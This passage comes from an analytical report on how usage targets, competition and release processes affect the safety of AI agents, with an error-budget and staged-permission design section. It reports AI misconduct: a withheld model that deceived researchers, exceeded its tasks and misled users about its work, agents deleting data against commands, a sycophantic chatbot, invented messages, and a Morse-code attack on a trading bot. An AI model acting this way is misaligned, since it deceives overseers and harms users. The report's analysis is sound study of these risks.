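| AWS cost tool, December 2025 | Probably | Narrow permissions, second approval | None direct | Fairly likely |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Yes | Settled safeguards for AI-assisted changes | None direct, though use had outrun safeguards | Unclear |
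| Replit, July 2025 | None known | Separation of test and live data | None | Yes |
| Meta's agent, March 2026 | Unclear | An effective check on the agent's advice | None | Unclear |
| Family photos | None known | Limits on deleting files | None | Yes |
| OpenAI's test, July 2026 | None known | A secure test environment | None | Yes |
| TV4, October 2026 | None known | A working backup | None | Yes |
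| Microsoft, November 2026 | None known to bear on it | Load tests on newer machines | None | Yes |

Agents can cause damage without an adoption target. Broad permissions and weak backups are found in homes, start-ups and AI labs as well as at Amazon. A target could still make these weaknesses more common. Testing this would require comparing how often incidents happen with and without targets, and the obvious place to look for that data is an incident database.

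### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database lists a number, date and short description for each incident, along with the alleged developer, the deployer, those harmed and the systems involved. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, and groups 11 of them under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

Fewer than 11 of the incidents bear on adoption targets. Judging by their titles, six involve attackers or fraudsters, including someone who used a Morse code message to get a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Two happened during AI labs' own tests. The other three are the Meta incident, an OpenClaw agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite her commands to stop, and an AI-assisted security report that allegedly got a company's web domains blocked.

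The database is growing quickly and had passed incident number 1,800 by late November, but its growth partly reflects what its editors look for. After reports of faked media around Kosovo's election, Atherton worked backwards through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 new incidents come from Kosovo, more than in the whole agent group. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. Comparisons over time need the same caution. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) counted 101 incidents for August to October 2025. The new batch is nearly 50% larger, but some of its incidents happened years earlier.

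The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that uses software to collect incidents from news articles. In mid-September 2026 it listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention.

A typical entry is the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), about a rental-management company that had a 30-hour outage after the deletion. The entry has fields for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the business function and the system's task, and an AI-generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident.

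The monitor gives no dependable count of agent incidents. Counting the entries labelled "human-out-of-the-loop", its term for high autonomy, would not give one either, because the label also covers systems that are not agents. For example, it appears on the OECD entry for a lawsuit over Meta's social media feeds, which recommend content without a person approving each step but are not agents.

Counts also depend heavily on the definition. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, compared with three in Atherton's latest batch. The two lists cover different periods, and Cyera has a reason to count generously because it sells protection against this kind of damage.

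Neither public database has a field for management pressure, such as a usage target, a launch deadline or a waived check. If a reporter mentions a target, it may appear in the description, but a search for the word would measure reporters' interest in targets. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by risk and by severity of harm. This makes the entries easier to sort but can't add information missing from the original reports.

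*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies a similar gap in technical information. Reporting systems rely mostly on public information, which leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browser history, so it is often impossible to work out why the agent acted as it did. Working out why a safeguard was missing requires different records: the log of who changed the permissions, the launch calendar and the related emails. Only the company has these, and it has little reason to publish them.

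### Why a count is not a rate

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

uses of agents × failures per use × share of failures that reach the database

Suppose a database goes from four agent incidents a month to 12. The table gives four invented explanations, all of which fit.

| Explanation | Uses a month | Failures per million uses | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
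|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 40 | 1% | 4 |
| People use agents more | 30 million | 40 | 1% | 12 |
| Agents or safeguards get worse | 10 million | 120 | 1% | 12 |
| Reporters take more interest | 10 million | 40 | 3% | 12 |
| Agents get better, and use soars | 60 million | 20 | 1% | 12 |

Only one of these explanations involves thinner safety margins, and in the last one agents have become twice as reliable. Nobody publishes total use, so we can't tell from the databases which is right. The databases also probably record only a tiny share of what goes wrong. They contain three relevant incidents from the whole world in a quarter, while Anthropic's sample alone had roughly 8,000 apparently irreversible actions, though most of those presumably did no harm.

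The same problem affects comparisons between companies. If eight in ten large software companies have a usage target and targets make no difference, about 16 of every 20 of their incidents will still happen at companies with a target. An article covering only those 16 could make targets look dangerous. Reporters also watch Amazon more closely than a mid-sized insurer, and Amazon's employees talk to newspapers, so a small outage at Amazon is much more likely to become public.

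A company could do far better with its own data, because it knows how many changes its engineers made and how many led to an emergency. Amazon could compare the failure rates of changes made with and without AI, before and after it set the 80% goal. It told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may well be true, but it is hard to assess without the failure rates.

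## How AI labs decide on a release

Every company that deploys an agent starts with the reliability the agent had at release, so a hasty release by an AI lab can reduce the safety margins of all the lab's customers at once. The release decision with the fullest public record is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI published its own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release.

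### The GPT-4o update

Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

1. Engineers trained many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety.
2. They ran an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.
3. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much.
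4. OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday.
5. Users complained at once about absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.
6. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination, but mainly to track progress.

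The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards higher scores, and this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.72. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.71. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, combined to make the model more flattering.

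The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to please users in the short term, and the test measured whether it did, so the test would tend to miss problems that this training caused. OpenAI overruled the vibe check, which used different evidence.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Three employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem by name but gave a vaguer formal verdict. The newspaper's sources also emphasised users returning daily, while the company wrote that users who tried the model liked it. But in its review, OpenAI lists usage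 patterns among its A/B test measures and admits that launching was "the wrong call".

Withdrawing HH only partly solved the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH can't explain most of these cases because it was live for only about five days.

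GPT-4o was working as a chatbot here, but the same training on user ratings could cause a different problem in an agent. Users presumably rate "done" more highly than "I couldn't do it", so the agent may learn to report success when it has failed.

### A metric without a target

Nobody has reported a numeric usage target for the April update. OpenAI used daily return as a metric, which ranks the candidates but doesn't set a level that counts as enough, as a target would. A metric alone can therefore put more pressure on safety than a target does. The table gives an invented example with three candidates.

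| Candidate | Extra daily return from usefulness | Extra daily return from flattery | Total in the A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 points | +0.2 points | +2.2 points |
| B | +1.5 points | +0.6 points | +2.1 points |
| C | +1.0 point | +2.0 points | +3.0 points |

The team running the A/B test can see only the last column. If it picks the highest total, it releases C. If its target is 2 points, it can release any of the three, so it can listen to colleagues who find C too flattering and release A instead. If its target is 3 points, it must release C or miss the target. A modest target can therefore protect the safety margin, because a team that has met it can stop pushing for more adoption.

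OpenAI did have numeric goals that year. Its leaders hoped for one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, The Information reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip*. It is unclear when they set that goal, so people may have had it in mind in April. The reported goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year dates from October and can't have influenced the GPT-4o decision. That month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff, which said OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and linked to a memo containing the 5% goal.

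Turley also wrote that GPT-5, the newer, safer version of the chatbot released in August, wasn't connecting with users. It flattered users less, and a team that included Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. In early 2026 OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had recovered, thanks to two updates with a warmer personality and better performance on workplace tasks.

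This is roughly what one would expect if the 5% goal pushed OpenAI back towards the warmth that had gone wrong in April. But a chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, and OpenAI had promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks. Better performance at work may also explain much of the growth. There is no public evidence that anyone waived a safety test to reach the 5% goal.

### User goals and sales quotas for agents

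OpenAI's clearest adoption target for an agent was for ChatGPT Agent, which it launched in July 2025 to carry out tasks for subscribers, such as building a financial model or buying ingredients for a dinner party. The Information reported in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* that the company wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent but missed that target.

How close OpenAI came to its goal depends on whether the goal referred to paying users or all users. Weekly use of the agent peaked around the launch, at four million paying users. That was about 11% of the 35 million who paid for ChatGPT, but 0.6% of all 680 million weekly users. If the goal referred to all users, OpenAI needed 68 million people to use the agent, almost twice its number of subscribers. It would have had to offer the agent to people who paid nothing, which would also have exposed far more people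 to the agent's mistakes.

Within months, fewer than one million paying users were using ChatGPT agent each week. OpenAI halved its forecast for 2025 agent revenue to $1.4 billion. Many people didn't know what to use a general-purpose agent for, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that problems with speed, reliability and security contributed to the low use. OpenAI turned to specialised agents, including one that recommends products.

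OpenAI missed its ambitious 10% target without visible damage to safety. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that kept and expanded the controls from the earlier agent Operator. Pressure to reach the target could have led OpenAI to remove the confirmations that make an agent slow and annoying. Nobody has reported that it loosened any controls when usage fell, but outsiders might not have heard if it had. The move to narrower agents probably increased the safety margin, since an agent that only recommends products can't buy the wrong one.

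OpenAI's agents became popular later, and better models seem to have been one reason. Codex, its coding agent, passed five million weekly users at the end of May 2026 and had roughly eight million by mid-July, according to company counts cited by The Next Web (2026). Overall use of OpenAI's agent tools rose about 2.5 times in the week after it released a new model, GPT-5.6, and a usage target has little to do with an increase like that.

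Microsoft has used sales quotas, which put pressure on the people who sell agents rather than those who build or use them. The Information reported in December 2025 that one American sales unit had asked its staff to increase customers' spending on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, by 50% in a year. Fewer than a fifth met that target, and Microsoft reduced the target to about 25% for the following year. The company replied that it had not lowered its aggregate sales quotas for AI products, which doesn't rule out a lower growth goal in one unit.

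A salesperson with a quota gains from the sale and loses nothing when the customer's agent fails. The salesperson's C in the break-even formula is therefore close to zero, and almost any agent seems worth selling. But the customer bears the loss and can refuse to buy, as many evidently did, which limits how much harm such a quota can do.

### What Meta and OpenAI did before launching Muse and Dots

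On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send email, book travel and fill in forms. At first it was available only to adults in the United States (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) is Meta's account of the preparations. Staff had used the agent since early 2026 and had given it access to their inboxes and calendars, which "didn't always work out as planned". Meta used other agents to attack Muse and paid outside security researchers to look for flaws. At launch, the company opened this bounty scheme to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000.

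Much of Muse's safety margin comes from containment. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, in a sealed-off area that holds no real passwords. Everything it does in the outside world passes through a gatekeeper called Sentinel, which the agent can't override. Meta sensibly assumed in its design that somebody may be attacking the agent through the data it reads. However, users can't tell from a list of safeguards how often the agent fails.

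Two months after Meta launched its Muse AI agent, employees were complaining about it. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts about purchases nobody had made and messages that seemed meant for other people. One man who used Muse for fishing weather and tides received the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. A woman was reminded to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, but didn't remember connecting Signal to Muse.

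Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, reports that these cases had at least two causes. Muse made up the bank balances and other random messages, which a member of Meta's AI team linked to built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. The Signal reminder seems to have come from Muse's access to the phone's notifications. One employee said Muse had this permission by default on Android, while Meta said users must opt in.

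The invented messages are the closest thing on public record to an agent failure caused by a push for usage. Meta wanted people to come back between sessions, so it had the agent start conversations, and the model apparently made up things to talk about. Sentinel was little help because it controls the agent's actions in the outside world, and these messages went to the agent's own user.

Even so, nobody has reported a numeric target behind those prompts. Meta does track weekly use, and The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives two counts from Meta's internal data. More than three million people give Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than four million use it in some way. If reading an unprompted message counts as use, the agent can raise the larger figure by sending more of these messages. A target based on the smaller figure would be safer.

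Meta replied that employees test versions the public doesn't have, and that it finds such problems through their feedback. That is a fair point, and it is unclear how many members of the public got similar messages. But people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times by then, so any fault the public version shared would already have been widespread.

OpenAI launched always-on agents called Dots on 29 September. Each one has its own computer and works only in the apps its user connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can set custom rules, and a separate check runs before an agent acts. OpenAI started with paying customers, though Altman told reporters to expect a product for "billions of people someday" (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). Starting with fewer users limits the damage from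 a fault that testing missed.

Muse is free, and Meta plans to take a cut of the transactions Muse carries out, so Meta has a financial reason to avoid any confirmation step that makes people abandon a purchase, even if nobody sets a target for purchases. Other companies can limit what agents do. JPMorgan Chase won't let agents act in its customers' accounts, and Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site. Amazon may well be protecting its own business, but the ban also keeps Muse from making mistaken purchases there.

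### Releases that were held back

On 28 September, the day before the Dots launch, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. It also regularly misled users about what it had and hadn't done.

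The decision set back OpenAI, which had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, an ability that an always-on agent needs. Dots runs on the older GPT-6 Astra instead, as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* confirms.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's release gate had changed since GPT-4o. In its 2025 review, the company promised to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. A year and a half later, it stopped a launch partly because of deception. OpenAI was also lucky to have an older model that it considered much better behaved, so it could be cautious and still meet its release date, like the English doctors who could admit a doubtful patient.

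Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. In June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found an unclear practical gain in discovering software flaws but a real jump in the ability to exploit them, which gave Anthropic some basis for its caution.

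However, Anthropic was worried about Mythos succeeding at something harmful rather than about its reliability, so the GPT-6.1 case is a better guide to what a lab does with an unreliable agent. Labs also have a strong incentive to publicise the releases they hold back, and outsiders can't count the releases that labs should have held back but didn't.

### Release rules and outside assessors

A release gate is less reliable when testers have less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside testers got to check new models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. That is probably true, but automated tests can find only the kinds of fault that someone thought to test for, and the GPT-4o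 update released that month had a fault that the tests weren't designed to find.

OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework that month, which sets the safeguards a model needs before release if it could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Under a new clause, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

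The case for this clause is fairly strong where the danger is misuse. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by holding its own back. The argument doesn't work for accidents. When a rival's agent pays refunds to the wrong people, OpenAI's own mistakes still cost just as much, so C and the break-even reliability stay the same. The framework deals with severe harm, so it is also unlikely to stop the release of an agent whose only fault is mishandling refunds.

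In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but a promise to pause is most valuable when rivals are pressing ahead, because that is when a company is most tempted to cut its testing. Neither company gave user growth as a reason for the change, and both were worried about what rivals might do.

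Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors much more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

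These assessors have no adoption target to meet, so the arrangement separates testing from rollout, which is advisable under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. The possible delays are a weakness because labs replace their models quickly, and a report published six weeks late could describe a model that many customers no longer use. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra and two related models in September 2026 and had planned another for October.

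### Competition, fundraising and launch dates

Each kind of pressure should be strongest at a different time, which helps to tell them apart.

| Source of pressure | When it should be strongest | Evidence from the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Usage target | Just short of the number, close to its deadline | OpenAI missed its 10% goal for ChatGPT Agent, with no known cut in safeguards |
| Competition | When rivals launch or gain customers | Turley's "Code Orange"; OpenAI's clause about rivals; Anthropic's dropped pause |
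| Fundraising | Before investors see the figures | OpenAI's growth forecasts to investors; worry about paying for computing |
| Launch date | In the last weeks before an event | OpenAI launched Dots at its developer conference, a day after cancelling a model |

Competition is the best-supported explanation for release decisions, because companies cite it in internal messages and their published rules. The timing of Dots also fits this explanation. Dots came out three weeks after Muse, and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* presents it as a direct challenge. But three weeks is too short to build such a product, so Muse could have affected only the release date and publicity.

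Usage targets and competition are partly connected, however. Turley's message described competition as the problem, and the memo listed 5% more daily users among the goals. A target with a deadline can pass competitive pressure on to people who would otherwise feel little of it, such as engineers who never think about Google, and it gives them a specific figure to raise.

Fundraising works in a similar way. OpenAI has told investors that it expects 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, about three times as many as in early 2026. This forecast may come to feel like a promise if the company needs those investors again. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the missed goals caused worry inside the company about whether it could support its infrastructure spending. OpenAI had also lost ground to Anthropic among businesses and programmers, so here too the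 effects of targets, competition and funding are hard to separate.

ChatGPT approached one billion weekly users about seven months after OpenAI's deadline, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). During those months, OpenAI had a strong reason to favour whatever brought users back. Someone with access to its launch records could check whether it overruled expert objections more often in that period than before or after, using an approach like that of Carpenter and colleagues' study of drug approvals.

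## Ways to set a target without losing the margin

An organisation can keep a usage target and still protect its safety margin if it decides beforehand what will slow the rollout. The table lists four designs that do this and one that drops the usage target. No published study seems to compare agent failures with and without any of these designs, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

| Design | How it protects the margin | Best evidence |
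|---|---|---|
| Error budget | Too many failures stop releases or cut the agent's permissions | Google's long use of it for online services; surveys of software teams |
| Paired measures | Failures count against usage | Injury data from firms under earnings pressure |
| Staged permissions | The agent gets more power only after enough clean runs | Mostly reasoning; small experiments on fixed limits |
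| Independent authority to stop | Someone with no usage goal can halt the rollout | Mostly reasoning; injury data from unionised industries |
| Outcome goals | Nobody gains from pointless use | Companies' own accounts |

### Error budgets

Error budgets come from site reliability engineering, Google's method of running large online services. A team sets a service-level objective, such as being available 99.9% of the time, and the remaining 0.1% is its error budget. The team can release new versions freely while some budget is left. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), Google's model policy, halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs once a service has exceeded its budget for the past four weeks. It also requires a written review of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget.

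A service-level objective (SLO) of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The AWS disruption of December 2025 lasted 13 hours, which is as much downtime as that SLO allows in about 18 months.

But the team wouldn't have to wait 18 months. With a rolling 30-day window, as Google Cloud (2018) explains, an overspend clears once the outage is more than 30 days old. Releases would resume after about a month, and a 44-minute outage would stop them for almost as long. With calendar months, an outage on day 1 freezes releases for the whole month, while one on day 28 may not delay any releases.

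The definition of downtime matters even more. The AWS disruption affected one region out of 39. If all regions had equal traffic and the budget counted failed requests worldwide, 13 hours in one region would count as 20 minutes of worldwide downtime, less than half of a month's budget. Releases could continue, although the 20% rule would still require a review.

The main attraction of an error budget is that launches stop once the agreed budget is spent, without anyone having to win an argument. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, uneasy engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe. According to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, an error budget also gives the people who launch features and the people who keep the service running a common goal. But management has to commit to the rule in advance, and Google's *Implementing SLOs* warns about objectives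 "without teeth".

Survey evidence supports the method less strongly than its reputation suggests. Stanke (2023), in *Reliability and SRE in the 2022 State of DevOps Report*, describes a J-shaped curve in data from DORA, Google's research programme on software teams. Light use of SRE was associated with worse reliability for users, and only teams that used it deeply saw benefits. Some teams may have adopted SRE because their services were already failing, which would make light use look worse than it is. The survey also covers SRE as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of error budgets. Still, a company that rushes to adopt an error budget a month before a big agent rollout shouldn't expect much from it.

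### A budget for an agent's harmful actions

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, extend the idea to agents with this formula:

budget = (1 − SLO) × number of decisions

Ordinary failures use up the budget, and so do actions based on invented facts, breaches of scope or policy, and cost overruns. As the budget shrinks, the agent loses autonomy and people review more of its work.

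Cutting the agent's autonomy is essential here. Google freezes releases because changes cause roughly 70% of its outages, according to Thurgood. But an agent can keep paying refunds to the wrong people even when no one changes its code, so a release freeze would not stop the harm.

The ten-week example shows how such a budget would work. If a failure loses 99 times what a success gains, the break-even failure rate is 1%, which can be the limit. The table covers the first four weeks after launch.

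| Weeks of testing | Usage | Tasks in four weeks | Failures allowed | Failures expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 3,200 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | 70% | 2,800 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 50% | 2,000 | 20 | 5 |

The team that tested for two weeks to reach its 80% target would use up the budget in two weeks, and its agent would lose permission to pay refunds unattended. If the team knows this beforehand, it has a reason to test for longer, even with the same usage target.

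Management can defeat the design by setting the limit too high. With an allowed failure rate of 2%, the rushed plan would stay just within its budget and nothing would happen. *Implementing SLOs* recommends that the people responsible for an objective agree that it is achievable. That is sensible for a mature service, but a team in a hurry can use it to argue for an easy limit. It is safer to base the limit on the damage a failure would do, and to set it before anyone has seen the agent's scores.

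Pointless tasks are another way around the budget, because every 1,000 of them allow ten more failures. A company can prevent this by counting only tasks that a customer or colleague asked for.

A simple count also gives a $20 overpayment the same weight as a deleted customer database. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model score each error's severity from 0 to 10, and a company could use similar scores as weights. For the worst actions, a single occurrence should probably use up the whole budget.

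Telukunta and colleagues classified reported agent failures and reviewed existing tools, but they did not measure whether a budget prevents harm. Google has come closest to using a budget for this purpose. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe in *AI in SRE* how agents diagnose and repair faults in Google's services. Before an agent acts, a safety system checks the state of the error budget, other incidents under way and the time of day. If the risk looks high, the system sends the action to a person for approval. The design is in daily use, and one of the agents has handled thousands of incidents. This is evidence that the design is practical, but without figures on how many harmful actions the checks prevented, we can't tell whether it works.

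### Pairing usage with a failure number

Counting only use that passes a quality test barely changes the incentive to rush. In the ten-week example, the rushed team completes 784 tasks correctly each week, and the team that tested for five weeks completes about 499. The rushed team comes out ahead because a failed task scores zero, the same as a task nobody gave to the agent. If each failure subtracts 99 points, the rushed team scores −800 and the careful team scores 375. A target therefore has to subtract failures from usage, weighted by the harm they do.

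Salesforce's "agentic work units" count completed work instead of tokens. Its customers had generated 2.4 billion units when Axios published *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026). Completed work is a better measure than tokens, but Salesforce both sells the agents and defines how the work is counted. Axios points out that the units could become another vanity metric.

In the DORA article *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026) recommends pairing measures of software delivery with the rate at which code has to be rewritten and the cost of each accepted change. Shopify replaced its AI leaderboard with a usage dashboard and added "circuit breakers" that catch runaway agents and flag unusual spending without relying on teams to report their own failures.

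Teams can game a failure number too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists policy violations and human interventions among the available safety measures, but a low intervention rate can also mean that people are rubber-stamping the agent's actions. Teams can also argue about what counts as a failure. Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has exceeded its budget may keep developing features instead of working on reliability if a company-wide network fault caused the outage. That is fair, but every exemption gives people a reason to argue that a failure qualifies for it. Amazon blamed its December outage on "user error", so a budget that exempted user error would have counted none of the 13 hours.

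*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests two precautions. One is to compare measures that should move together. If reviewers approve more of an agent's work without changes while engineers undo more of it, the reviewers have probably become careless. The other is to attribute a failure discovered months later to the original action, which would otherwise remain on record as a success.

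It also helps if someone outside the team does the counting. Among firms under earnings pressure, Caskey and Ozel found lower injury rates where injuries raised insurance premiums more. That is only a correlation, and injuries are easier to count than bad refunds, but it is the best evidence for pairing a target with a failure number. Halving MedTech Corp's usage quota had a measured effect on filler, and a company could test a paired failure number the same way, by introducing it in some branches before others.

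### More permissions after enough clean runs

With staged permissions, an agent starts with few permissions and gets more as its record grows. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) gives the agent a separate permission level for each skill. To move up, the agent needs evidence of competence and a person's recorded approval, but it moves down automatically when quality drops. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds minimum observation periods and a waiting time after a demotion, so the agent doesn't keep switching between levels.

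This design works well with a usage target that counts people at every level. A company could reach a target of 80% of its staff with an agent that drafts refunds for a person to approve, without giving the agent more power. The lower levels can be valuable in themselves. In a controlled comparison at Google, engineers got incidents under control 10% faster when they had AI-written suggestions about the cause, with people still approving and making every repair.

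A period without incidents can be misleading unless somebody counts the runs. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that reconsiders how much freedom an agent should have after it has installed routine software updates for a quarter without incident. If the agent installed 100 updates in that quarter, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. One practitioner has proposed widening an agent's authority once reviewers approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that no measurement supports that figure. The refund agent would need an approval rate of at least 99%.

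A bad agent can also pass by luck if its team can keep retrying the test. An agent that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of completing its next 100 runs without a failure. If the team restarts the count after each failure, the agent will get 100 clean runs in a row after about 330 runs on average. Getting the 299 clean runs in a row needed to show a failure rate below 1% would take it about 21,000 runs on average. A gate should therefore require many clean runs in a row, and the team should have to find and fix the cause of a failure before restarting the count.

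Simulated runs count for less than live ones. An agent that trades well with pretend money has shown that it can follow its limits, but not that it can cope with a live market where its own orders move prices. A shadow stage, in which the agent handles live cases but nobody acts on its answers, can supply some of the missing evidence. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes one for agents that map floods and other disasters from satellite images. But none of these agents has formally passed even the first gate, because no benchmark reports both measurements the gate requires. A company that adopts a gate like this has to build the test first, or people will soon ask for exceptions.

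Fixed limits on what an agent can do have shown modest benefits in tests. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports experiments in which each agent had a fixed sum for ordering stock. The limit stopped panic buying and cut total supply-chain costs by a further 3% for a small model that was already performing well. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), researchers switched off an AI system's own safety layers. Without the permission filter, three unauthorised actions reached the business application, whose ordinary access checks stopped all three. Both results concern limits that stay in place. Whether it is safe to relax a limit after a certain number of clean runs remains untested.

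### Someone who can stop the rollout

Google's reliability engineers have a "Red Button" that can pause everything the company's repair agents are doing, block new actions, or withdraw permission to act unattended across the whole fleet. This is the closest documented example of an independent authority to stop agents, but its independence depends on how Google evaluates those engineers. They are also preparing for a fourfold increase in the speed of software development, so they may be under pressure too.

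A person with the power to stop a rollout needs protection from the target, but shouldn't be judged only on accidents. A safety officer who is blamed for failures and gets no credit for successes has the opposite incentive to a salesperson with a quota. For that officer, v is 0 and the break-even reliability is 1, so no agent is reliable enough to approve.

Needless delay also causes a loss, which can be measured in the same units. The carefully tested refund agent gains 375 a week, so stopping it for four weeks without good reason loses 1,500, about as much as 15 failures. Thurgood's policy limits this loss by ending the halt as soon as the service is back within its objective. Someone who stops an agent should likewise have to state what evidence would let it start again.

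It also matters who can overrule the decision. In Thurgood's policy, disputes go to the chief technology officer. In a company with an adoption target, that officer may have promised the board 80% adoption, so disputes should go to somebody else. The outside assessors at AI labs are more independent, but being free to publish criticism gives them less power than being able to stop a release would.

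The case for this design rests mainly on multitask theory and common sense. Caskey and Ozel found that firms under pressure to meet earnings forecasts had lower injury rates where unions were strong. This gives the design some support, because unions have no forecast to meet.

### Replacing usage goals with outcome goals

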